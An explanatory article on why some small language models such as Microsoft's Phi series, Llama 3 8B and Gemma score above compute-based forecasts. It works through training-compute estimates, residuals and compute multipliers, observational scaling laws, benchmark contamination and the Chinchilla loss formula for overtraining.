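# Why some small language models beat compute-based forecasts: overtraining, training data, distillation and contamination

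## Compute trends and the small models that beat them

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train one by adjusting its internal numbers on a very large body of text. Researchers have known since about 2020 that models improve in a regular way as the amount of computation used to train them increases. Forecasters therefore plot the test scores of published models against size or computation, fit a curve, and use it to predict the next model's score.

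Some small models score well above the compute trend. The best known are in Microsoft's Phi series, which began in 2023, but small models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families also score higher than their size would suggest. Several different causes could explain these scores, and a forecaster who picks the wrong one will also mispredict the next model.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

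Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the model's size, N, is how many it has. Software cuts text into pieces called tokens before the model processes it. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. D is the number of tokens processed in training, and a page processed twice counts twice.

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Loss measures how far off the predictions are. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss on a token is 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 10%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and zero if it gave 100%.

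Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes, and a simple formula estimates it:

C = 6ND

For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to change the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as the extra work that long passages require.

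The first Phi model makes a convenient example. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, described phi-1, a model of 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs. They ran it through a collection of about 7 billion tokens some eight times over, 51 billion tokens in all, so

C = 6 × (1.3 × 10⁹) × (51 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

"Textbooks Are All You Need" lists phi-1 with a dataset size of 7 billion tokens in its table of competing models, but using that figure for D makes the compute estimate seven times too low. The estimate can be checked against the hardware used. Training took 770 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s, which can each perform about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the maximum for the whole run was 8.6 × 10²⁰ operations. With the correct D, the formula gives a little under half that maximum, which is an ordinary level of chip utilization.

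This long first stage produces a base model, which continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers usually then train it on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses to produce an instruction-tuned model. Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* (2023) presents a base model, while Google DeepMind releases its Gemma 4 models in both forms.

A forecaster has to know which form of a model produced a score, because later training can change the score a lot with very little extra compute. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that a computer marks automatically, phi-1 solved 29% after its first stage of training, which took nearly four days. Gunasekar and colleagues then trained it for seven more hours on Python exercises, and it solved 50.6%. StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%. By the formula, StarCoder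 took about 230 times as much compute as phi-1. It scored about five points higher than phi-1 did after the first stage, but seventeen points lower than phi-1 did after the exercises.

### Why loss is smooth and scores are not

Loss falls smoothly toward a floor as compute grows, and each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the loss that remains above that floor. The floor exists because text is never fully predictable (many names can follow "my sister is called"). A common explanation for the smoothness is that the loss averages over billions of small predictions. Some depend on spelling, some on grammar, and others on arithmetic or an obscure fact. Models learn the common patterns before the rare ones, and no single gain is large enough to show as a jump.

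A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, behaves differently. On MMLU, a widely used exam with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. No model can pass 100%, and mistakes in the answer key put the practical ceiling somewhat lower. Scores therefore tend to trace an S: flat near the guessing rate, steep in the middle, flat again near the top. A usual way to write the curve is

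score = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where g is the guessing rate, c the ceiling, k the steepness and m the point on the compute axis where the rise is half complete.

All-or-nothing marking makes the bend in the curve sharper. If a problem takes ten steps and every one has to be right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves about one such problem in a thousand. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises quickly. A ten-point gain may therefore take little compute in the middle of the S and a great deal near the top.

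### Terms for the gap and its causes

A *residual* is a model's actual score minus the score a fitted trend predicts for it. If the trend predicts 50% and the model scores 62%, the residual is +12 points. The trend can relate scores to parameter count (the *size trend*) or to training compute (the *compute trend*). A model can be far from one trend and still on the other, just as a girl who is tall for her age may be of ordinary height for a child of tall parents.

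Meta trained Llama 3 8B on more than 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 2 70B, from the year before, has nearly nine times as many parameters, but Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the two models got the same score, Llama 3 8B would be far above the trend for its size but close to the trend for its compute.

Training is *compute-optimal* when the developer splits a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. The 2022 Chinchilla study put the best split at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Overtraining* means going well past that ratio, usually because a smaller model costs less to run every time it is used. Under the Chinchilla rule, an 8-billion-parameter model would get about 160 billion tokens, but Meta trained a model of that size on more than ninety times as many.

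*Synthetic data* is training text that another language model wrote or rewrote. In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model on the output of a teacher model, either the text it generates or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone because they also show how likely each alternative was. The two ideas overlap. For example, the Python textbooks that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote for phi-1 are synthetic data, and training phi-1 on them is a kind of distillation. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers both in a single chapter.

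*Contamination* means that the training data contains benchmark questions or close copies of them, as when a student has seen the exam paper. *Training on the test task* is milder and harder to rule out. It means that the developer chooses training data to suit the kind of task in the benchmark, without using the actual questions. This is like students working through past papers, which isn't considered cheating but makes their scores hard to compare with those of students who didn't.

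### The models

Microsoft has made the boldest claims for small models. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed that a 3.8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with 45 billion parameters, and attributed the result entirely to the training data. In April 2025, *One year of Phi* introduced versions of Phi-4 trained to reason at length. According to McKay's *Microsoft’s Phi-4 Reasoning Models Push the Limits of Small AI*, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning outperforms a DeepSeek model five times its size. The latest Phi release, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, came out in March 2026 and also handles images. VentureBeat reported that it used about 200 billion tokens of multimodal data.

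Microsoft is now replacing Phi with Aion Instruct, a 2.3-billion-parameter model, in some of its own products. Windows is moving to it from Phi Silica, which has 3.8 billion parameters (Al-Joundi, 2026, *Microsoft Aion Instruct*), and it has already replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). Google's current generation is Gemma 4 (Gemma Team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*).

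| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Claim made for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 2023 | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | Gunasekar and colleagues: beats far larger models at short Python problems |
| phi-2 | 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | Microsoft Research: matches or beats models up to 25 times larger on complex benchmarks |
| phi-3-mini | 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | *Phi-3 Technical Report*: rivals Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 |
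| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | over 15 trillion | Meta: state of the art at its scale |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2024 | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | Google: ahead of GPT-3.5 in blind votes by users |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | Microsoft: beats its own teacher, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 4 trillion | Google: competitive with Gemma 2 27B |
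| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 2026 | 15 billion | about 200 billion multimodal, on top of Phi-4's | Microsoft: competitive with models of similar size |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2026 | 2.3 billion "effective", 5 billion in all | not given | *Gemma 4 Technical Report*: roughly matches Gemma 3 27B |
| Aion Instruct | 2026 | 2.3 billion | not given at announcement | Microsoft: quality comparable to Phi-4-mini on everyday web tasks |

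Claims that a small model beats a larger one can be broader than the results support. Microsoft Research wrote that phi-2 outperforms Llama 2 70B at coding and mathematics, but by its own figures phi-2 is ahead in coding (53.7 to 38.3) and behind in mathematics (61.1 to 64.1). The scores for phi-3-mini depend heavily on the subject. In Microsoft's tests it got 68.8% on MMLU, just above Mixtral's 68.4% and a little below GPT-3.5's 71.4%. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, it got 64.0%, against 82.2% for Mixtral and 85.8% for GPT-3.5. *Phi-3 Technical Report* acknowledges that the model is too small to store that much factual knowledge. A model like this has a separate residual for each benchmark, and the residuals can differ in sign.

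Outsiders also cannot calculate 6ND for the newest models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 4,096 of Google's chips for training E2B but gives neither the number of tokens nor the length of the run. Even N is debatable, because the "effective" count omits more than 2 billion parameters in lookup tables. These tables take up memory but need very little arithmetic, so the effective count is the sensible one for estimating compute. By that count, Gemma 3 27B is twelve times the size of E2B, but only about five times the size if the lookup tables are included.

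E2B's scores also come from a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gemma 3 has no such mode. The reasoning takes extra computation every time someone uses the model, which C = 6ND leaves out because it covers only training. E2B is well ahead of Gemma 3 27B on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition (37.5% to 20.8%), and behind it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (60.0% to 67.6%). This is roughly what one would expect if the written reasoning contributed much to E2B's scores, but a comparison of this kind cannot show whether it did.

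### What could explain the gap

A small model may beat a forecast simply because the forecaster got its training compute wrong. Someone who knows only a model's size and assumes 20 tokens per parameter will underestimate the compute of an overtrained model by a large factor. Using the real token count will remove part of the gap between the forecast and the model's actual performance.

Microsoft favours better data as the explanation. *Phi-3 Technical Report* points out that scaling laws assume a fixed source of data. A developer who filters out uninstructive text may get more from each token. But other language models did much of the filtering for the Phi series and wrote part of the text, so the effect of better data is hard to separate from the help of a stronger model. Some of the Phi models' ability may therefore have come from the compute used to train the stronger model, which their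 figures for C leave out.

Benchmark scores may overstate a model's ability, because the questions leaked into the training data or because the developer chose training data that resembled the test format. Microsoft Research acknowledged in its phi-2 announcement that public benchmarks might leak into training data, and said that phi-2 still outperformed Mistral 7B and the Llama 2 models on internal Microsoft tests. Architectures and training methods also improve every year, so almost any new model, whatever its size, will do well compared with a forecast based on older ones. These explanations can all apply to the same model, and the practical problem is to find out how much each contributes.

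The answer matters beyond ranking small models because laws, like forecasts, use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3 8B used about 14 times less compute than that, and phi-3-mini about 130 times less. If better data or distillation lets developers do with 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 10²⁵, a fixed threshold will miss models it was meant to catch, and compute-based forecasts will predict dangerous capabilities later than they arrive. If the high scores came from leaked test questions, the threshold still corresponds to roughly the same capability, and lowering it would burden developers needlessly. Overtraining would not affect the case for a compute threshold, but it would undermine any rule based on parameter count.

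## Measuring how far a model lies off the trend

To measure how far a model lies off a trend, a forecaster chooses reference models and a quantity to predict scores from, then fits a curve. The model's distance from the curve can be expressed in benchmark points (the residual) or in multiples of training compute (the compute multiplier). These two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, and both depend heavily on which reference models and predictor the forecaster chose.

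### From scores to a compute multiplier

The reference models should come from one family, with the same architecture, data and training methods at every size. Developers improved their methods in the same years that they increased compute, so a curve fitted to models from different developers and years overstates the effect of compute by including some of the gains from better methods. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of compute separately within each Llama generation. The family should also include models that score about as well as the one under study, because otherwise converting its score into an equivalent amount of compute requires extrapolation.

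A change of units turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. Rescale each score so that it runs from 0 at the guessing rate g to 1 at the ceiling c:

s = (score − g) / (c − g)

Then take the logit, which is the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s), and fit

logit(s) = k(log₁₀ C − m)

by ordinary linear regression. Here k and m are the steepness and midpoint of the S-curve, as before. Putting a model's compute into the fitted equation gives the predicted score needed for the residual.

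For the multiplier, run the equation backwards. Start from the score the model actually got, find the compute C_eq at which the reference family would reach it, and divide by the compute the model really used:

log₁₀ C_eq = m + logit(s)/k

multiplier = C_eq / C

Phi-2 and the Llama 2 family make a good test case. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested dozens of models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, with the same style of prompt and the same marking program. The answers are numbers a model has to work out, so guessing almost never succeeds, and g = 0 and c = 1 will do. The curve below goes through only the three Llama 2 base models.

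| Model | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Actual score | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 14.1% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 55.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| phi-2 (2.7B) | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² | 56.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 50.2% | 52.3% | 16.1% |

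The fit gives k = 1.99 and m = 23.81, so a Llama 2 model would need about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to solve half the problems. Phi-2 used 2.27 × 10²² FLOP, which has a base-10 logarithm of 22.36. The logit of its predicted score is therefore 1.99 × (22.36 − 23.81), or about −2.9, which corresponds to 5.2%. It actually scored 56.6%, a residual of +51 points. That score has a logit of 0.27, which the Llama 2 family would reach at about 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing this by phi-2's compute gives a multiplier of 39.

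The multiplier is the more reliable of the two numbers. Phi-2 used just over a quarter of the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, so the prediction of 5.2% is an extrapolation, and three data points are too few to show how the curve behaves at that scale. The multiplier depends mostly on the top end of the curve, near Llama 2 70B, which scored 1.4 points lower than phi-2 and used 37 times as much compute.

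The multiplier also stays fairly stable when the test conditions change. Zhang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a different prompt, and the multiplier from those scores is 32. It is 30 with the scores that Microsoft Research published for the same four models, even though phi-2 falls behind Llama 2 70B in the Microsoft scores.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a cruder method that does not use the curve, devised to measure improvements made after training. The method finds cases where a smaller improved model beats a larger ordinary one, divides the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's, and keeps the highest ratio on each benchmark. On Zhang and colleagues' main scores, phi-2 beats Llama 2 70B, which gives a ratio of 37. On Microsoft's scores, phi-2 beats only the 13B model, and the ratio drops to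 7. Because a difference of a few points can decide whether the largest comparison counts, the result is best read as a lower bound.

### A multiplier belongs to a reference family and a scale

The multiplier of 39 is relative to Llama 2, and the choice of reference family affects the result. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides scores and compute estimates for 77 base models, which can be used to calculate multipliers against other families. On MMLU, phi-2's multiplier is about 14 against Llama 2 but 3.4 against Qwen1.5, a family that Alibaba released two months after phi-2. Phi-2's score is the same in both calculations, but the multiplier is smaller against Qwen1.5 because that family scored higher than Llama 2 for the same compute.

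Multipliers also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new training method as a function f(C), such that the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C. A single multiplier is the value of that function at one point. Phi-1.5, phi-2's predecessor, scored 32.4% on GSM8K with about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and its multiplier relative to the Llama 2 curve is roughly 240. Phi-2 used 19 times as much compute, and its multiplier is a sixth as large. The two models had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but it is a good reason not to apply phi-1.5's multiplier to a much larger model.

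The residuals for these two models show the opposite. Phi-1.5 scores 32 points above its prediction and phi-2 scores 51 points above. The curve predicts less than 1% for phi-1.5, and since no prediction can go below zero, phi-1.5's residual cannot exceed its score of 32.4 points.

Even with a fixed reference family, the slope is uncertain, and small errors in it grow when the forecaster converts capability into compute. Ho and colleagues write a model's overall capability as k ln C + b, where k is again the slope. A recipe that raises b by Δb reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and could not explain the difference. A capability gain of 0.3, roughly half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on their scale, corresponds to a reduction in compute by a factor of 4.5 with the first slope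 and 12 with the second.

### What size and compute leave out

Parameter count doesn't reflect how long a model trained. Llama 3 8B is 34 points above the size trend in the table but 2 points below the compute trend, which takes its 15 trillion training tokens into account. Phi-2 is about 50 points above both trends. Microsoft trained it on fewer tokens than any Llama 2 model, so it is slightly further above the compute trend than the size trend.

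In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) turned the size comparison into a measure they call capability density. They trained small reference models and fitted two curves, one predicting loss from size and the other predicting benchmark scores from loss. They used these curves to calculate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's scores. Density is that number divided by the given model's actual parameter count. It is below 0.1 for the first Llama models and about 3 for Gemma 2 9B.

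The reference models in this calculation are always trained on a trillion tokens, however many the model under study had. Longer training therefore counts as an improvement in quality, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger training sets, along with better data. This makes density a reasonable guide to the cost of running a model, which depends mainly on its size, but a much weaker guide to the cost of training one.

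Training compute accounts for the number of tokens but not the choice of text, so 6ND is identical for two developers who use 10²³ FLOP on very different data. It also covers only the final training run. Ruan and colleagues describe Phi as "a clear outlier in compute efficiency" and suspect that the reason is the uncounted compute used to generate its training text with other models. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their compute analysis because they have the same problem of uncounted compute. Microsoft Research built phi-2 partly by transferring knowledge from phi-1.5, but adding phi-1.5's compute raises phi-2's total by only 5%.

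### Predicting one benchmark from the others

The third option is to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, and Ruan and colleagues used this pattern to build what they call an observational scaling law. It requires no new training runs because it uses models that others have already published.

The analysis began with the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first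 three together explained about 97%. The first is close to a general average, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

Call a model's values on these three components its capability, S. The law has two parts. For a model in family f,

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

where θ_f is the rate at which the family gains capability as compute grows, and ν_f is its starting level. Then, for any other benchmark the forecaster wants to predict,

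logit(score) = β·S + α

where β holds one weight for each component. The subscript f appears only in the first equation. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but a given capability is supposed to produce the same score whichever family it came from. Within families, the first component did rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

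This explains why an efficient family can be far off the compute trend and still fit the benchmark trend. If a new family matched Llama 2 except for a higher ν, and the difference was equivalent to 39 times more compute, its model at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP would have the same S as a Llama 2 model at 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The two models would be the same point on a plot of score against S, but on a plot of score against compute they would be far apart at the same height, with the new family's model well above the Llama 2 curve.

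Ruan and colleagues also convert capability back into compute. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a straight line for each family, β·S + α = w_f log C + b_f, with w_f = β·θ_f and b_f = β·ν_f + α. To find how much compute family f would need to match a model, take that model's S and solve:

log C̄ = (β·S + α − b_f) / w_f

They call C̄ the model's f-equivalent FLOPs and use Llama 2 as the reference family. Dividing C̄ by the model's actual compute gives a multiplier like the one in the GSM8K example, but it draws on several benchmarks and so depends less on luck in any one of them. C̄ can be calculated even for models whose compute is secret, such as GPT-4.

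A single number can't describe how a real model family differs from Llama 2, so the law needs several components. Phi-2's multipliers, for example, vary widely across benchmarks. In the next table, the GSM8K row repeats the earlier result. The other rows apply the same method to Ruan and colleagues' scores, with a line through Llama 2 7B and 70B.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | phi-2 | phi-2's multiplier |
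|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 12.8% | 29.9% | 49.4% | about 220, extrapolated |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 14.1% | 55.2% | 56.6% | 39 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.8% | 69.8% | 57.9% | 14 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 53.1% | 67.3% | 61.0% | 14 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 77.7% | 87.3% | 74.9% | 2 |
| XWinograd (pronoun puzzles in several languages) | 75.5% | 82.5% | 52.7% | none: close to guessing |

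Quoting a single multiplier for phi-2 means choosing one of these rows. The model was exceptional at code and arithmetic, good at exam questions, and nearly ordinary at HellaSwag. A law with only a general component would miss this pattern. Ruan and colleagues found that three components gave the most reliable predictions.

To test the law, they fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the other 30. On tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable, such as unscrambling words, predictions from capability had much smaller errors than those from compute. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the capability curve fitted the Phi models, while the compute curve did not.

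The 47 models used for fitting included phi-1.5 and phi-2, so that last result shows only that one curve can fit the Phi models along with the others. A forecaster who had never seen a Phi model might not have predicted their scores.

Other benchmarks are also a poor guide if something has inflated all of them. If a developer's training data suits every popular test equally well, S and the score on the target benchmark rise together, and the residual stays near zero. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their law does not account for contamination. A large residual against other benchmarks is more informative, since it means that something affected this benchmark in particular. The cause might be leaked questions, but it might equally be honest specialization. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and several did worse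 than predicted on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Ho and colleagues interpret this as a difference in what the companies were aiming for.

The law also requires some scores before it can predict others. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster knows only the planned compute and also has to estimate the family's θ and ν.

### Errors in the inputs

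The most common mistake in estimating compute is to use the size of the dataset for D instead of the total number of tokens processed, including repeated passes. For phi-1, this would make the multiplier about seven times too large. Microsoft Research's figure of 1.4 trillion tokens for phi-2 already counts repeated passes. That figure is consistent with the hardware, since 96 A100 chips can perform at most 3.6 × 10²² FLOP in 14 days, and 6ND is 63% of that, which is high but possible.

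Base and instruction-tuned models need separate curves because tuning can change a model's score substantially while adding very little training compute. In Zhang and colleagues' results, tuning raised Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score from 50.2% to 75.2% and lowered Gemma 7B's from 51.9% to 32.5%. Measured against the Llama 2 base models, Llama 3 8B has a multiplier of 0.9 before tuning and 3.2 after it. Comparing only base models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, many developers now mix instruction data into the main training run.

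Prompts can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues' main prompt contains five solved problems from GSM8K's training set, while their alternative uses solved problems from elsewhere and words the answers differently. DeepSeek's deepseek-math-7b-rl scored 18.7% with the first and 76.0% with the second. The scoring program marks an answer wrong if it is not in the expected format, so a low score may mean only that the model formatted its answers differently.

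Most models' scores differed far less than this, but the differences are still large enough to distort a comparison. Llama 2 13B scored 23.6% in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation and 34.2% in Microsoft's. A forecaster who combines Microsoft's score for phi-2 with Zhang and colleagues' scores for Llama 2 gets a multiplier of 48. The opposite combination gives 24. Xiao and colleagues take this risk on a larger scale because they use each developer's own reported scores where available.

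### Scores near the floor or ceiling

Scores close to the guessing rate contain almost no information about compute. The largest model in Pythia, a family of research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, took about 170 times as much compute as the smallest, but their MMLU scores in Ruan and colleagues' table are 25.6% and 25.3%. A multiplier calculated from scores like these would be meaningless, as would one calculated from phi-2's result on XWinograd, where each puzzle has two possible answers.

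With the slope from the GSM8K example, one point corresponds to about 5% more compute at a score of 50%, but nearly 30% more at 95%. Near the ceiling, a few errors in the answer key can therefore change the multiplier noticeably. A benchmark on which the model and its reference family score in the middle of the range avoids the problems at both ends.

Multiple-choice tests are noisy even in the middle of the range. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through five model families as compute increased. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability that models gave to the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other options, only about 40% of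 questions had a correlation that high, and the correlation was weaker still when they marked answers simply right or wrong. Whether a model picks the right option depends on how much probability it gives the wrong ones, which changes much less regularly with scale. A residual of a few points on a single multiple-choice benchmark may reflect only this irregularity.

### Studying only the models that made headlines

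People investigate phi-2 because its scores were surprising, and this selection biases the measurement upward. Suppose 100 models all lie exactly on the trend, but errors of the kinds just described scatter their measured multipliers with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The highest of the 100 will typically look nearly six times as efficient as it is. If people single out that model for its high score, its multiplier will probably shrink when someone measures it again on a different test.

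Zhang and colleagues found something like this when they tested several little-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard. Many did substantially worse on GSM1k, a newly written set of similar problems. The models ranked highly because of their scores, so the group was bound to include a disproportionate number with inflated scores.

Some methods build in the bias by selecting only the top results. Xiao and colleagues fit their trend only to the models with the highest density at each date, and conclude that maximum density doubles about every three months. This rate describes the record holders, and the fit includes any overstated score that sets a record. Keeping only the highest compute ratio on each benchmark has a similar effect.

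Analysts can avoid picking models for their results by settling the list before looking at scores, for instance by taking every base model released in a given year with a published size and token count. They can also publish predictions in advance, as Ruan and colleagues did in May 2024. That September, they checked their fitted curves against 20 models released in the meantime, which nobody could have picked for their results. The capability curves again predicted better than the compute curves.

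## Correcting the forecast for overtraining

On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 34 points above the Llama 2 trend for its size and 2 points below the trend for its compute. Overtraining produces this pattern. An overtrained model beats others of its size because it has trained on more text. But the extra text also takes compute, and a larger model trained on less text with the same total compute would have reached a slightly lower loss. Overtraining alone therefore can't lift a model above a compute trend that runs through compute-optimal models.

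### Loss at a fixed budget

The Chinchilla study trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can get below. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

If a developer keeps N fixed and adds tokens, the third term shrinks while the others stay the same, so the loss keeps falling toward E + A/N^α. This is why overtrained models lie above the size trend.

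Now keep compute fixed instead. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens has to be C/6N, and the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss traces a U, with its lowest point where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the compute-optimal model size, making the model 1% larger and the training text 1% shorter lowers the model-size term of the loss by as much as it raises the data term. An overtrained model is smaller than this optimum, so its loss is higher than the minimum for the same compute.

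Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrote the formula in terms of compute and the number of tokens per parameter, M = D/N. If α and β are equal, which is roughly true, and η is half of α, then

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) C^−η

with a = 6^η A and b = 6^η B. M appears only inside the brackets, so it changes the height of the compute curve but not its slope on a logarithmic plot. Gadre and colleagues found this in their own models, which gave parallel lines at ratios from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. *InfoLaw* (2026), which fits a similar law that also accounts for data quality and repetition, again found nearly parallel curves at two degrees of overtraining.

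The formula also gives the increase in loss from overtraining. If a model has m times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, its loss above the floor is (m^η + m^−η)/2 times the minimum for its compute. The next table uses α = 0.31, the average of the Chinchilla study's two exponents.

| Tokens per parameter, relative to the optimum | Increase in loss above the floor | Compute used, relative to a compute-optimal model with the same loss |
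|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6% | 1.04 times |
| 10 times | 6% | 1.5 times |
| 94 times (Llama 3 8B, if the optimum is 20) | 26% | 4.4 times |

Mild overtraining barely raises loss for a given amount of compute, because the U-shaped curve of loss against tokens per parameter is flat near its minimum. Gadre and colleagues found that models with 10, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter were all close to the best loss for their compute. The penalty then rises steeply, and even a small increase in loss can take a lot of extra compute to offset, because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

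*Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) tested this directly, though on models of audio and text. It fitted a curve to seven compute-optimal runs and extended it to four overtrained models. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, was trained on 4.5 times the optimal number of tokens, and the smallest, with 135 million, on 940 times. All four had a higher loss than the curve predicted for their compute, and the gap was larger for the smaller, more heavily overtrained models.

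The rule assumes that the reference models are close to compute-optimal. If they were trained on too little text for their size, an overtrained model could beat their trend by being closer to the optimum. The Llama 2 family has the opposite problem at its lower end. Its 70B model was trained on 29 tokens per parameter, but its 7B model was trained on 286, so the Llama 2 curve already includes some of the penalty for overtraining.

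### Llama 3 8B against Llama 2 70B

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, give the Chinchilla study's coefficients as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Llama 3 8B, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(8 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.175 + 0.084 = 1.949

The table compares this with Llama 2 70B and with a hypothetical model that uses Llama 3 8B's compute at 20 tokens per parameter. The last column repeats the calculation with coefficients that Sardana and colleagues fitted to their own models, some of which were far more overtrained than any in the Chinchilla study.

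| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, Chinchilla coefficients | Loss, later refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.949 | 2.101 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.921 | 1.981 |
| Hypothetical, 20 tokens per parameter | 77 billion | 1.55 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.929 | 1.984 |

Only the differences within a column are meaningful, because the coefficients depend on the training data and architecture, and Meta's differed from those used in both sets of experiments. The calculation also extrapolates a long way, since the largest dataset in the Chinchilla study was 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount used to train Llama 3 8B.

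Llama 3 8B is last in both columns, but the estimated effect of overtraining depends on the coefficients. With the Chinchilla coefficients, its loss is 1% higher than the hypothetical model's, and a 60-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would have matched it with 60% of the compute. With the refit, its loss is 6% higher, and a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have matched it with about a seventh of the compute. Forecasters can therefore rely on the direction of the correction, but its size is uncertain.

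The coefficients also predict the optimum poorly. For this budget, the Chinchilla coefficients put the lowest loss at about 36 billion parameters and 95 tokens per parameter, rather than 20, while the refit puts it at fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the Chinchilla study's published formula was inconsistent with the study's two other methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) then refitted the original data using three ways of counting parameters. The best ratio was about 20 each time, so the 20-to-1 rule is more robust than the coefficients usually quoted with it.

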